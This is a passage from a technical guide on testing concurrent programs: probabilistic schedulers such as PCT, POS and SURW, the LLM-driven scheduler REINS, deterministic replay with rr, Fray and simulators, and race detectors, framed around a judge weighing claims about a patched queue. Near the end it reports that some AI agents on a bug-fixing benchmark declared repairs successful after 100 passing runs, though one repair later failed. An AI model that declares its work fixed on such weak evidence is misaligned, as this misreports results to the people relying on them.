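Burckhardt and colleagues based their method, Probabilistic Concurrency Testing (PCT), on the observation that most races require only a few steps to occur in a particular order. They define a bug's depth, d, as the smallest number of ordering constraints that guarantees the failure, whatever the order of the remaining steps. Using an object before another thread has created it has a depth of 1, because the only constraint is that the use comes before the creation. A lost update like the one alleged in the queue typically has a depth of 2, because thread B must update the slot number after thread A reads it and before A writes its own update.

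The tester supplies the number of threads (n), the maximum number of steps in a run (k), and the depth to search for (d).

1. The tool gives every thread a different random priority between d and d + n − 1.
2. It picks d − 1 random steps as change points and assigns them the priorities 1 to d − 1, which are lower than any thread's starting priority.
3. It always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't blocked. When the run reaches a change point, the thread that took that step drops to the change point's priority.

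With two threads and a depth of 2, the starting priorities are 2 and 3, and the single change point has priority 1. Suppose thread A starts with priority 3 and the change point falls just after A reads the slot number. A drops to priority 1, and B runs until it has stored all its items. A then resumes with the old slot number and overwrites an item B stored there.

Burckhardt and colleagues proved that each run finds a bug of depth d with a probability of at least

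1/(n × k^(d−1))

The proof multiplies the probabilities of independent random choices that together are enough to produce the failure. The thread that has to wait at the start gets the lowest starting priority with probability 1/n, and each of the d − 1 change points falls on the right step with probability 1/k.

For a program with 2 threads, 100 steps and a bug of depth 2, the bound is 1/(2 × 100), or 1 in 200. The formula for repeated runs then gives at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure within 598 runs, even though two threads and 100 steps allow up to about 2¹⁰⁰ schedules. If no failure appears, the defender can cite the 598 runs as evidence against a bug of depth 2, because such a bug would go unseen in that many runs at most 5% of the time.

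The guarantee is much weaker for the queue test in its original form. With eight threads, 10,000 items and three steps per deposit, a run has at least 30,000 steps. The bound is then 1 in 240,000, far below the alleged rate of 1 in 2,000. Cutting the test down to two threads and a few dozen items would give a challenger a more useful guarantee. Naming the suspect variable also helps, since *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2012) shows that the bound improves when the search is limited to bugs that involve only a few variables.

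The bound, however, is a worst case for a program with only one vulnerable moment. In the queue, nearly every deposit could lose an item, so the real probability should be much higher. Burckhardt and colleagues also found probabilities above the bound in their tests.

| Program | Share of runs that failed under stress | With random pauses | With PCT | PCT's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
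| FFT (scientific calculation) | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| LU (scientific calculation) | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Barnes (scientific simulation) | 0.74% | 1.01% | 49.16% | 50% |
| PBZIP2 (file compression) | 0 | 0 | 70.1% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad (data processing) | 0 | 0 | 16.4% | 0.002% |

Barnes falls slightly short of its guarantee because the tool, unlike the algorithm, occasionally lowers the priority of a thread that seems to be making no progress. Otherwise, a high-priority thread could loop forever while waiting for a low-priority thread to act.

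The bound also rests on assumptions. The test must use an input that can trigger the bug, and must detect the failure when it happens. The n and k used must be at least as large as the true values, and the bug's depth must be no greater than d. The tool must also control every relevant choice, which is why Burckhardt and colleagues wrote their own scheduler instead of using the operating system's priorities.

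A subtler assumption is that every run is an interleaving of the threads' steps. Modern processors and compilers may reorder a thread's memory operations, so a program can produce results that no interleaving explains. *Dynamic Robustness Verification Against Weak Memory (Extended Version)* (2025) discusses a version of probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) adapted to this reordering and notes that it still can't produce some possible executions.

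### Other ways to sample schedules

PCT wastes effort on orders that make no difference, such as which of two threads first updates its own private counter. Yuan and colleagues designed partial order sampling (POS) to concentrate on steps that conflict, meaning that they use the same variable and at least one changes it. POS gives every step its own random priority and runs the available step with the highest priority. It then gives a new random priority to each waiting step that conflicts with the one that just ran. Otherwise, a step that had been passed over once would probably have a low priority and would keep being passed over.

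The paper's worked example is a ten-step program that fails only when its steps run in one particular order. A random walk finds that order with probability 1/128, PCT with probability 1/200 and POS with probability 1/48. POS also had the highest success rate on 20 of 32 harder cases from SCTBench, a standard collection of programs with concurrency bugs.

*Selectively Uniform Concurrency Testing* (Zhao, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) aims to make every interleaving equally likely. Two threads of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways. A random walk produces two of these with probability 1/32 each, but most with probability only 1/512. Choosing each thread with probability proportional to its remaining steps corrects this. If thread A has one step left and B has four, B goes next 80% of the time.

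In a large program, most interleavings differ only in unimportant ways. The full method, selectively uniform random walk (SURW), therefore applies the rule only to a chosen set of steps, such as all uses of one variable. It decides in advance which thread will take the next of these steps and holds the others back. In one test with 99 threads that write to shared variables and one that checks them, SURW found the bug in about 200 runs on average, while none of the other methods tested found it in 200,000 runs.

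No method is best for every bug. Zhao and colleagues also used RaceBench, a set of larger programs into which researchers have inserted 1,500 bugs. With 50,000 runs per base program, SURW found 944 bugs, POS 885, a random walk 489 and PCT 461 at best. Zhao and colleagues attribute PCT's result mainly to long runs and bugs with depths of up to 12. Long runs and deep bugs both increase the factor k^(d−1), which makes PCT's guarantee almost useless.

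### REINS: from a suspicion to a schedule

All these methods search without information about what the program is supposed to do. A challenger in a debate usually has more information, because it has read the code and suspects a particular variable. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) uses an AI agent to turn such a suspicion into instructions for a scheduler.

The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, starts with records of which threads used which variables in real runs. It reads the relevant code and proposes hypotheses about what could go wrong. For each hypothesis, it writes a plan with ordering constraints ("this step must come before that one") and state constraints ("this variable must be true when that step happens"). The tool first checks that the variables and lines of code in the plan exist. The scheduler then holds back threads that would break the plan, releases the thread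 whose turn it is, and chooses at random among threads that don't affect the plan.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a bug the system found in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript and WebAssembly engine. SpiderMonkey keeps a list of compiled code blocks and a separate flag that records whether the list contains anything. When WebAssembly code tries to read memory outside its permitted area, the engine should report an ordinary error. In the simplified version of the bug, it checks for such reads only if the flag is true. A lock protects the list, but the thread that removes a block updates the flag only after releasing the lock.

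| Step | Main thread | Worker thread | Blocks in list | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | removes the last block and counts 0 left | | 0 | true |
| 2 | | adds a new block | 1 | true |
| 3 | | sets the flag to true | 1 | true |
| 4 | | makes a forbidden read, which the check catches | 1 | true |
| 5 | sets the flag to false, using its old count | | 1 | false |
| 6 | | makes another forbidden read, with no check, and crashes | 1 | false |

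The agent's first plan required only that the worker set the flag to true before the main thread set it to false. Every run followed this order, and none crashed. The agent worked out that the main thread was changing the flag before the worker began reading memory. The worker then added another block, which set the flag back to true before any read could go wrong. The second plan therefore required the worker to begin reading before the main thread changed the flag, and to read again afterwards. It also required the flag to be true when the main thread overwrote it. A run that followed this plan crashed. Mozilla's developers have since fixed the bug, along with two others that REINS found in SpiderMonkey.

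Zhang and colleagues compared REINS with other schedulers on 52 small programs with one bug each and on the 1,500 bugs in RaceBench. Every tool had five hours per target. RFF, one of the other schedulers, uses the results of earlier runs to favor execution orders it has not yet tried.

| Method | Small programs in which it found the bug (of 52) | RaceBench bugs found (of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| REINS | 48 | 769 |
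| SURW | 46 | 731 |
| RFF | 47 | 645 |
| PCT, depth 10 | 43 | 489 |
| Random walk | 35 | 439 |
| PCT, depth 3 | 44 | 413 |

On the small programs, REINS did not find meaningfully more bugs than the other methods. It needed far fewer controlled runs, about 100 at most, while the others needed thousands for the hardest programs. But the agent's reasoning made it 100 to 1,000 times slower overall, with a median of about seven minutes to the first failure. On RaceBench, each target took between 84 minutes and five hours and used between 5.7 million and 153 million input tokens, the units of text a model processes. About 90% of these tokens were cheap rereadings of stored text.

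The 38-bug lead on RaceBench is also fragile. Each tool ran only once, and the comparison left out POS, which came a close second in Zhao and colleagues' test. SURW had found 944 of the same 1,500 bugs when it had more runs. The five-hour limit therefore matters a great deal, and a judge with plenty of computing power might do just as well with a low-overhead random method.

REINS did clearly worse than the best rival on three of the 15 RaceBench programs. On raytrace, for example, it found 36 bugs and SURW found 60. Many of the bugs it missed appear only when a variable reaches a particular value after a long series of interleavings. The agent identified what was needed but could not control every step. REINS also can't switch threads in the middle of a line of source code, whereas SURW and RFF can.

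Some RaceBench bugs need a different input from the one the tools received, so no schedule could have exposed them. REINS detects only crashes, failed checks and hangs. The queue keeps running after it loses an item, so the challenger would have to end the test with a check that every item had arrived.

### Making an allegation testable

When a plan produces no failure, REINS records whether the planned order occurred. If it did not, the runs did not test the hypothesis, because the conditions it describes never arose. If it did occur, the hypothesis is wrong as stated, although a more precise version may be right, as in SpiderMonkey.

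A judge can use the same distinction in the queue debate. The challenger would have to state its allegation as a plan in which thread A reads the slot number, thread B reads the same number before A advances it, and both then store an item in that slot. The judge would then give the plan to a scheduler and look at the result.

- If an item disappears, the judge has seen the alleged fault happen. The plan also names the variable involved, so the judge can tell a fault in the queue from a miscount by the test's own tally.
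- If the planned order never occurs, the patch may prevent it, for example by using a single processor instruction that both reads and advances the slot number. But the scheduler may simply have failed to arrange it. REINS releases a held thread when no other thread can run and abandons the plan after a time limit. The record of how far each run got tells the judge where to look in the code.
- If the order occurs and every item arrives, the challenger has described the fault incorrectly and must revise the plan or withdraw the claim.

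The judge should allow a limited number of revisions to the plan. Zhang and colleagues examined 68 bugs that REINS found in five versions of a video encoder. The first plan exposed 45 of them, the second exposed 16, and later plans exposed only seven. In 91% of cases, the failure appeared within 20 runs of the plan that exposed it.

The same experiment shows why a plausible explanation isn't enough reason to accept a suspected race. The agent listed 453 suspicions about the video encoder and investigated 159 of them by running plans or studying the code further. About 28 of the 159, or 17.6%, triggered a bug. When the agent had no records of real runs and relied on the code alone, the share fell to 6.6%. Some of the unsuccessful investigations may have concerned real bugs that the scheduler could not trigger, but a challenger who has only read the code hasn't proved much.

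### Whether a forced failure counts

The defender may accept that the queue lost an item but object that this happened only because a tool stopped a thread at the worst possible moment.

This objection fails if the program could have followed the same schedule without the tool. An ordinary operating system does not guarantee when it will pause a thread or for how long, so the defender's claim covers every schedule the system could produce. Choosing a harmful schedule is no more artificial than choosing the numbers 3 and 3 to break the tree program.

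Some tools don't meet this condition. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) require that any behaviour seen under *Fray*, their controlled scheduler for Java programs, could also occur in the original program. Fray leaves the program's own locks in place and adds others to control the order in which threads run, so it avoids schedules that the original locks would forbid. Li and colleagues point out that an older tool, IMUnit, can cause deadlocks that the original program doesn't have, leaving threads waiting for each other forever. A challenger who relied on such a tool could present a failure that the tool had caused.

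Developers have accepted most of the failures found with Fray as real bugs. Li and colleagues ran it on 2,664 existing tests from three widely used Java projects, and 371 failed under some schedule. They traced these failures to 18 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 16 and fixed 12 when the paper appeared.

Other kinds of interference need more care. A long pause may make the program exceed a time limit, and whether that is a fault depends on how the program is specified to behave when it runs late. If the system guarantees each thread a turn within a millisecond, a schedule that holds a thread back for a second violates that guarantee.

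The same reasoning applies to fault injection, where a tester makes part of the system fail on purpose. Refusing the queue's request for more memory is a fair test if the operating system may refuse such requests. Corrupting the slot number directly in memory is fair only if the queue is supposed to work despite damaged memory. The challenger may add a pause to the queue's code, since the operating system could pause the thread there anyway, but removing a lock would make it a different program.

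Even a fair forced failure is weak evidence of how often the fault will occur in use. PBZIP2 never failed in a million runs under heavy load, so by the rule of three its failure rate under those conditions was probably below 3 in a million. Under PCT it failed 70% of the time, at least 200,000 times as often. This is partly because the bug appears only if the main thread has not yet shut the program down, and PCT holds that thread back by design.

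The failure rate also depends on the tool. One SCTBench program failed in 99.99% of runs under both a random walk and POS, but in only 0.68% under PCT with a single change point. Another never failed in 10,000 runs under a random walk, but failed in 17% of runs under POS. These percentages measure how well each method suits the bug, not how often a user of the program would experience the failure.

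A single failure under a forced thread schedule can prove the challenger's claim that the patched queue can lose an item, provided that schedule could also occur without intervention. It is not evidence for the alleged failure rate of 1 in 2,000. The judge can check that rate only with ordinary runs of the unmodified test on the named machine.

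## Recording, replaying and simulating a failure deterministically

A scheduler may need thousands of runs to make the queue lose an item. Once one run has failed, deterministic replay reproduces the failure every time by fixing every source of variation in the recorded run. The challenger therefore does the long search, and the judge checks the result with a single run, as with any other executable counterexample.

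### What has to stay the same

Processors are mostly deterministic, so a program that starts with the same memory contents and receives the same inputs will almost always do the same thing. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that a replay tool therefore needs a boundary around the program. The tool saves everything that enters from outside and anything inside that could vary, and later reruns the program with the saved values.

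Tools differ in where they put this boundary. rr, the subject of that paper, puts it around a group of processes (running programs) on a Linux machine. Fray, the controlled scheduler for Java, puts it around the program's own threads. The developers of FoundationDB, a database that runs on many machines, built a simulator that contains the whole group of machines. The simulator makes its random choices from a seed, a starting number that determines every later "random" number.

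| What can vary | rr | Fray | FoundationDB's simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of threads | Runs one thread at a time and saves each switch | Saves which thread it chose at each step | Runs all the machines in one thread |
| System calls (requests to the operating system, such as reading a file) | Saves the results | Repeats file reads and writes | Simulates the disk |
| Time | Saves clock readings | Saves clock readings but ignores time limits | Simulates the clock |
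| Random numbers | Saves those that come from outside the program | Calls Java's generator again | Generates them from the seed |
| Network messages | Saves them | Offers no guarantee | Simulates the network |

A replay can fail if the recording omits even one source of randomness. Suppose each thread in the queue test chose at random how many items to deposit at once, and the recording left out the random numbers. A replay with different numbers would make the threads execute different steps, and the saved switches between threads would no longer match those steps.

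### rr: recording a process

Mozilla started rr to debug its Firefox browser. rr works on ordinary compiled programs, without changes to their source code.

1. rr runs all the threads on one processor core, one at a time, and decides when to switch.
2. When the program makes a system call, rr saves the result, including any changes to the program's memory.
3. When rr interrupts a thread, it saves the exact point. It can't simply count instructions, because the processor may count an instruction twice if it has to restart it. rr instead counts completed conditional branches, which are places where the program chooses between two paths, and saves that number with the contents of the processor's registers.
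4. During replay, the program carries out its own instructions again. rr skips most of the system calls, copies their saved results into memory, and switches threads at the saved points.

A replay therefore doesn't need the original network connection or remote server. The judge can also use it to investigate the failure, because rr works with a debugger that can run a program backwards. In the queue debate, the judge could start at the end, with 9,999 items counted, and work back to see whether a second thread had overwritten a slot or the test had miscounted.

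O'Callahan and colleagues measured rr's speed on a laptop with four cores. The figures are multiples of the normal running time.

| Task | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Firefox tests of web forms | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| Network test of Samba, a file-sharing program | 1.57 | 1.23 |
| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Compiling a program with up to eight jobs at once | 7.85 | 11.93 |

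The compilation is slow partly because it normally uses several cores. The queue test has eight threads and could be slow for the same reason. If those threads normally keep eight cores busy, running them on one core takes about eight times as long, even before the overhead of recording. At one second per normal run, 5,990 recorded runs would take more than 13 hours. The challenger would spend that time, and the judge would replay only the run that failed.

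Storage is a smaller concern, since rr's logs are manageable for a short test. O'Callahan and colleagues measured at most 19 megabytes per second, excluding copied file contents, which take up almost no extra space on some file systems. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) still describes the logs as quite large and proposes recording only thread scheduling and the messages between threads.

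A more serious problem is that the failure may not happen while rr is recording. Threads that take turns on one core may hardly ever collide over the slot number. O'Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that rr misses some bugs for this reason, and added a "chaos mode" that makes its scheduling more random.

Some failures can't occur under rr. It runs only one thread at a time, which hides faults that depend on the processor reordering memory operations. rr also blocks programs from using the graphics processor (GPU) directly, and it can't reliably replay a program that shares memory with another program outside the recording. The 2017 version did not run on ARM processors or most cloud services, and it offered little support for moving a recording to another machine. A judge should therefore check that the current version can replay the challenger's recording on the judge's own machine.

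### Fray: controlling threads inside Java

Java programs run inside a virtual machine, which has its own threads for jobs such as freeing unused memory. rr records those threads too, although their order rarely matters to the program. Li and colleagues designed Fray to control only the program's threads, using a method they call shadow locking.

1. As the program loads, Fray adds an extra lock, the shadow lock, around each operation that coordinates threads. These include taking an ordinary lock and using an atomic variable, which lets threads share a value safely.
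2. Fray's scheduler holds all the shadow locks at first. A thread that reaches one has to stop.
3. Once every thread has stopped, the scheduler picks one that would be able to continue and releases the shadow lock it is waiting for.
4. That thread runs until it reaches another shadow lock, has to wait for another thread, or finishes. The scheduler then chooses again.
5. If the test fails, Fray saves its list of choices. A replay makes the same choices in the same order.

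Li and colleagues proved that Fray can reproduce any failure caused by the order of threads, provided that the program has no data races and no other source of variation. In a data race, two threads use the same ordinary variable without coordinating, and at least one of them changes it. Without data races, swapping two neighbouring steps from different threads does not change the result, as long as neither step coordinates threads. The proof uses these swaps to turn a failing run into one that switches threads only where Fray can.

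What Fray finds in the queue could depend on the condition about data races. If the patch keeps the slot number in an ordinary variable, Fray normally can't switch threads between reading the number and updating it, so it would miss the lost update. If the patch uses an atomic variable but reads and updates it in two separate operations, Fray can switch between them and expose the fault. Fray has an option that allows a switch at every use of shared memory, but it makes tests much slower and still doesn't reproduce the effects of memory reordering.

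Li and colleagues tested Fray on 53 programs with known bugs. Fray found 46 of the bugs when it chose threads at random, while rr's chaos mode found 26. Fray's median slowdown was 3.2 times on the 28 programs where they could measure it. The comparison somewhat favors Fray, because its developers ran the tests and had removed the data races from those 28 programs when translating them into Java. Six of the seven bugs Fray missed involved data races. rr found two of those six, as well as the seventh bug, a deadlock.

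A bug that Fray found in Lucene, a widely used search library, shows how replay could help in a debate. In February 2024, Lucene's developers recorded a test failure that they could not reproduce, and they tried several fixes without success. Fray found the failure again and gave them a run they could repeat, and they fixed the fault about six months after the first report. Fray also found a four-year-old bug in Kafka Streams, a data-processing library, that appeared when two threads closed the same stream at once. The developers already had a test that could trigger the bug, but they had never seen the steps happen in the order needed.

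Fray can produce failures that are possible but very unlikely, because it removes pauses and time limits. A ten-second pause may end before another thread has taken a single step. Java's rules allow this, but some developers declined to fix such bugs. Of the 363 test failures that Fray found in three Java projects with partial order sampling, 204 depended on timed waits. A challenger who relies on Fray should say whether the failure depends on such unlikely timing.

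### Simulating a whole system from a seed

rr and Fray record programs on one machine, whereas a database failure may need a lost message on one machine and a crash on another. FoundationDB's developers built their simulator before the database itself, according to the paper *FoundationDB*.

1. The database code reaches the network, disk, clock and random numbers only through parts that the developers can replace. In testing, simulated versions take the place of the real ones.
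2. The simulator runs all the database servers in one process and one thread, so only one thing happens at a time.
3. Random numbers generated from the seed decide what the users do, when messages arrive and which machines fail.
4. When nothing is happening, the simulated clock jumps to the next event.
5. If a check fails, anyone with the same code, settings and seed can repeat the whole sequence.

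The simulator also makes the database behave in unusual ways that its rules permit, such as returning an error from an operation that usually succeeds.

Simulations can be fast because they skip idle time. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* gives a typical ratio of ten simulated seconds to one second of computing. Its developers estimate that they have run the equivalent of about a trillion processor-hours, allowing for the unusually harsh conditions in their tests. They report that cutting off a random group of machines one by one and then reconnecting them in a different order is particularly good at exposing rare faults.

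TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, uses a similar simulator. A challenger with a specific suspicion can also write the sequence of events by hand. According to TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026), this takes 30 to 40 lines of code and gives an answer within milliseconds.

Most software was not built for simulation, so Antithesis, a company co-founded by former FoundationDB engineer Will Wilson, runs unmodified programs inside a deterministic hypervisor, software that imitates a complete computer. The company's *Verify every pull request* advertises that Antithesis can repeat the exact instructions of any program for x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. The hypervisor runs the whole system on one core, so it probably can't expose faults that depend on memory reordering between cores.

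A simulation is only as accurate as its imitation of the outside world. *Testing Distributed Systems with Deterministic Simulation by Will Wilson [Talk]* (2018), notes on a talk about FoundationDB, warns that developers may overlook a situation or misunderstand how an operating system behaves. FoundationDB's team therefore also tested real machines and repeatedly cut their power. This exposed a bug in a library that helps machines agree on shared data.

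TigerBeetle's simulator also missed a bug in how the database answered queries, although the simulator could run that kind of query. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) describes how Jepsen, an outside testing group, found the bug by testing the real database.

A simulator can also err by producing failures that could never happen. For example, a simulated disk may lose data it has confirmed as stored, even though the database's specification assumes disks never do this. The defender should then identify the unrealistic rule, and the judge can check it against the specification.

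### What a successful replay proves

If the judge replays the queue recording and the test again counts 9,999 items, the program has failed on one sequence of steps and inputs. That failure refutes the defender's claim that every item arrives, provided the sequence could occur in normal use and the test counted correctly.

The replay, like any forced failure, is not evidence of how often the failure occurs. Repeating it 100 times adds no evidence, because the tool forces the same sequence each time.

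The judge must also decide whether to trust the recording. During an rr replay, the program receives the results stored in the log, so a challenger who altered the log could make the operating system appear to return something it never would. rr can compare checksums (short values computed from the contents of memory) to check whether a replay matches the original run. These checksums are a debugging aid and don't protect against forgery. O'Callahan and colleagues explicitly assume that the recorded program will not try to interfere.

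Fray leaves less room for forgery, because the judge reruns their own copy of the program, which performs its own file operations. The challenger's file mainly supplies the thread choices, clock readings and hash codes (numbers Java programs use to organise data). A seed leaves even less room, because the challenger can't use it to set individual events. The judge then mainly has to trust the simulator, and should get it from a source both debaters accept.

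If a replay doesn't fail, the program may still have the fault. The recording may have left something out, or the judge's processor may differ in a way that matters.

The judge also cannot test a repair just by replaying the old seed. If the repaired program draws one more random number than before, every later event in the simulation may change. The test could then pass because the dangerous sequence never happened, even though the fault is still there. An rr recording cannot test the repair either, because it replays the old program.

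### What the challenger should hand over

For the queue, a complete submission would include:

- **The code version.** This means the exact source code of the queue, the patch and the test. Developers usually identify it by a Git commit, a code computed from the contents and history of the files. TigerBeetle's *Deterministic Simulation Testing* explains that its simulator needs only this and the seed to reproduce a failure.
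- **The build.** The judge needs the compiler version and settings, and a cryptographic hash of the finished program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
- **The environment.** An image (a complete copy) of the operating system and libraries lets the judge recreate the software. The challenger should also name the processor model, since an image doesn't include the hardware.
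- **The replay data.** This is the rr recording, Fray schedule or simulator seed, with the tool's version, its settings and the exact command to run.
- **The expected failure.** The challenger might predict that 9,999 items will arrive and that item 4,217 will be missing because threads 3 and 6 wrote to the same slot. An unrelated crash would then not count as confirmation.

The judge must also confirm that the replay data belongs to the disputed program. This matters most for rr, which replays the copy of the program saved with the recording. A dishonest challenger could submit a genuine recording of a different, broken queue. The judge should build the agreed source code and compare the hashes of the resulting program and its libraries with those in the recording.

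Even when the debaters are honest, two builds of the same source code can have different hashes, because some compilers insert the date or a folder name. The debaters can avoid this problem by agreeing on one finished build before the challenger starts searching. An honest challenger can also spoil a recording by accident, because rr sometimes saves space by storing a link to the program file instead of a copy. Overwriting that file with a new build then changes the program in the recording.

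With Fray or a simulator, the judge can run the agreed build directly, but should check that the challenger hasn't changed the test. The judge should then replay the failure at least twice. If the replays differ, the tool has missed some source of variation. The judge should also run the same test on a simple queue that is known to work, because a faulty test that always reports 9,999 items would look like a reproducible failure.

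## What can be inferred from runs that pass

So far, all the evidence against the queue has come from runs that lost an item. A run in which all 10,000 items arrive can also be evidence against the queue if its record shows that nothing in the program made the threads take turns. Passing runs are also the defender's main evidence that a fault is absent or repaired, but they are much weaker evidence for that claim.

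### Finding a race in a successful run

A race detector is a tool that records the steps of each thread during a run and looks for data races, in which threads make conflicting use of a variable without coordinating. The usual method relies on an ordering called happens-before. Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples*, define it with three rules. Step X happens before step Y if X came first in the run and at least one of these is true:

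- The same thread carried out both steps.
- X released a lock that Y then took.
- X happens before some other step, which itself happens before Y.

Detectors usually track this order with vector clocks, which are lists of counts, one for each thread. A thread's own count goes up by one at every step. When a thread releases a lock, the detector copies the thread's list to the lock. When another thread takes that lock, the detector updates that thread's list, keeping the larger of the two lists' numbers in each position. X happens before Y exactly when no number in X's list is larger than the matching number in Y's.

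Suppose threads A and B each deposit one item, and A finishes before B starts. The table shows reading and writing the slot number as a single step.

| Version | Step | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old queue | A takes the lock | 1 | 0 |
| | A updates the slot number | 2 | 0 |
| | A releases the lock | 3 | 0 |
| | B takes the lock | 3 | 1 |
| | B updates the slot number | 3 | 2 |
| Patched queue, no lock | A updates the slot number | 1 | 0 |
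| | B updates the slot number | 0 | 1 |

In the old queue, A's update has the list (2, 0) and B's has (3, 2). Neither of A's numbers is larger than the matching number in B's list, so A's update happened before B's. In the patched queue, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each list has one number larger than the matching number in the other, so neither update happened before the other and the detector reports a race, although both items arrived safely.

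An unordered pair of updates proves a data race because only coordination, such as a lock, can force one thread to wait for another. Without such coordination, the program also permits a run in which the two updates collide. The guarantee covers only the first race in a run, since the threads might have behaved differently afterwards if that race had gone the other way.

A race detector could save the judge thousands of runs. If the patched queue keeps the slot number in an ordinary variable without a lock, nearly every run contains unordered updates, even if items rarely go missing. A single run under the detector should expose them. The detector's report also identifies the variable, so the judge can tell a race on the slot number from a race on the test's own tally.

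### What a race report leaves open

A data race need not cause a visible failure. Two threads may both set a flag to "true" without coordinating, and the result is the same whichever goes first. In other cases, a harmful order may be possible but extremely rare. Some languages, including C and C++, don't define what a program with a data race does, so a challenger can fairly call any data race in those languages a fault. But claiming that a program has a data race is different from claiming that it loses an item, and the judge should decide which claim is under debate.

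A program can also be free of data races and still fail because of the order of its steps. *Find Bugs in Concurrent Programs* (Li, 2025) gives the example of a bank account holding 100. Two threads each check that the balance is large enough, then try to withdraw 100. As written, the program has a data race. Suppose a programmer removes it by making each thread hold a lock during the check, releasing it, and taking the same lock again for the subtraction. A race detector would then have nothing to report, but both threads could still check the balance before either subtracts, leaving the account at −100.

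The queue has the same problem if the patch reads an atomic slot number in one operation and writes it back in another. The controlled scheduler Fray can expose that fault, but a race detector can't. If the slot number is an ordinary variable, normally only the race detector can expose the fault. A judge who doesn't know how the patch works should therefore use both.

A clean report also covers only the run that the detector recorded. Suppose thread A updates the slot number, then takes and releases a lock for an unrelated purpose. Thread B takes and releases the same lock, then updates the slot number. In the recorded run, A gets the lock first, which orders its update before B's, so the detector finds no race. If B gets the lock first, nothing orders the two updates.

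A race detector can even prevent the behaviour it is meant to detect. *Dynamic Robustness Verification Against Weak Memory (Extended Version)* calls this the observer effect. In its example, x and y start at 0. One thread sets x to 1 and then reads y, while another sets y to 1 and then reads x. On an ordinary laptop both threads can read 0, because the processor may reorder memory operations. Under ThreadSanitizer, a widely used race detector, that result disappears, because the detector's record-keeping adds coordination between the threads. For the same reason, ThreadSanitizer never reveals the race in a well-known faulty version of Dekker's algorithm, a method for letting only one thread at a time into a section of code. The paper's remedy is a second tool, RSan, which checks whether reordering could produce any behaviour that would be impossible if each thread's operations took effect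 in the order written. If it could, a clean race report is weaker evidence that the program has no races.

### Checking a fixed number of steps

Race detectors slow programs down because they update their records at every step. Al Thokair and colleagues designed a detector called RPT that examines a limited number of steps, however long the run is. The tester chooses two numbers, ε and δ, and RPT guarantees the following:

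- If the run has no happens-before race, RPT never reports one.
- If at least a fraction ε of the run's steps would have to change to make it free of races, RPT reports a race with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the run has a race but is closer than that to being race-free, RPT may give either answer.

RPT works by checking random stretches of the run. This can't produce false alarms, because whether two steps are ordered depends only on them and the steps between them. Let m = 4T + 2h, where T is the number of threads and h is the largest number of locks held at once. Each stretch is 4m/ε steps long, and RPT checks r of them, where

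r = 15 ln(1/δ) / (2ε)

Al Thokair and colleagues proved that when a run is at least ε away from race-free, a random stretch contains a race with probability at least 2ε/15. The chance that none of the r stretches contains a race is then at most (1 − 2ε/15)^r, which is below δ. The proof requires a run of at least 12m/ε steps, and RPT checks shorter runs in full.

The fixed number can be large. With eight threads, at most one lock held at a time, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, RPT checks 1,727 stretches of 13,600 steps each, or up to 23.5 million steps. That is still fewer than the median of about 135 million steps in the runs Al Thokair and colleagues recorded for their experiments.

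For a run of that length, however, the guarantee applies only if at least 1.35 million steps would have to change, far more than for one isolated pair of racing steps. RPT did much better in the experiments than the guarantee requires, usually finding a race even when only about one step in ten million triggered a warning. In 29 of the 149 recorded runs, fewer than 5% of the racing pairs were close enough to fit in one stretch. RPT found a race in 84% of attempts on these runs, on average, but failed on all 50 attempts for one of them. A defender can use a clean RPT result as good evidence against a race that recurs throughout a run, as the queue's would, but not against a single unordered pair.

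### Declaring a bug fixed after 100 passes

A repair can still be faulty if the defender admits the lost update, repairs the queue and reports that the test now passes. In February 2026, the PASTA lab at Carnegie Mellon University published Spaghetti Bench, a benchmark of 39 concurrency bugs in Java programs. Some of the AI agents that tried to fix these bugs ran the test in a loop, up to 100 times, and declared success when every run passed. One such repair, to a program called WorkStealQueue, failed under Fray at iteration 2,616. Access to Fray did not help every agent, and one model did worse with it.

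Stopping at the first failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the runs were independent, a first failure at iteration 2,616 would be compatible with any rate between about 1 in 700 and 1 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. Even at the high end of that range, 100 runs would all pass 87% of the time. These rates apply under Fray's scheduling, and the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

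One hundred passes are stronger evidence that a repair had an effect if the original program failed often under the same conditions. If the unrepaired queue lost an item in one of every ten runs under a controlled scheduler, the chance of 100 straight passes with an ineffective repair would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The judge could be confident that the repair had an effect. But it might have removed only the most common cause of the failure and left a rarer one, and by the rule of three the failure rate could still be almost 3%.

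An agent that never saw the original failure can't make this comparison. In DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench*, agents must trigger the failure as well as find and repair its cause. The benchmark, which was still in development in July 2026, contains about 200 real bugs in four languages.

### Trying every schedule within a bound

A defender can make a much stronger claim after testing every possible schedule, but the number of schedules grows very quickly with the number of threads and items. If each deposit takes three steps, two threads can interleave in 924 ways when each deposits two items, and in 48,620 ways when each deposits three. Three threads depositing two items each can interleave in more than 17 million ways. Tools save work by recognising when different schedules lead to the same state, but the full queue test, with eight threads and 10,000 items, still has far too many schedules to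 check them all.

The usual answer is to shrink the test. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) did this in *CONCUR* to grade concurrent Java programs written by 23 language models. Each of their 115 tasks specified a small number of threads and repetitions. They checked the programs with Java Pathfinder, a model checker, which works through the states a program can reach. It looked for deadlocks, data races and uncaught errors, among other problems. It followed each sequence of steps up to ten times as far as the reference solution needed, and had a time limit, which was nine seconds in the configuration they print.

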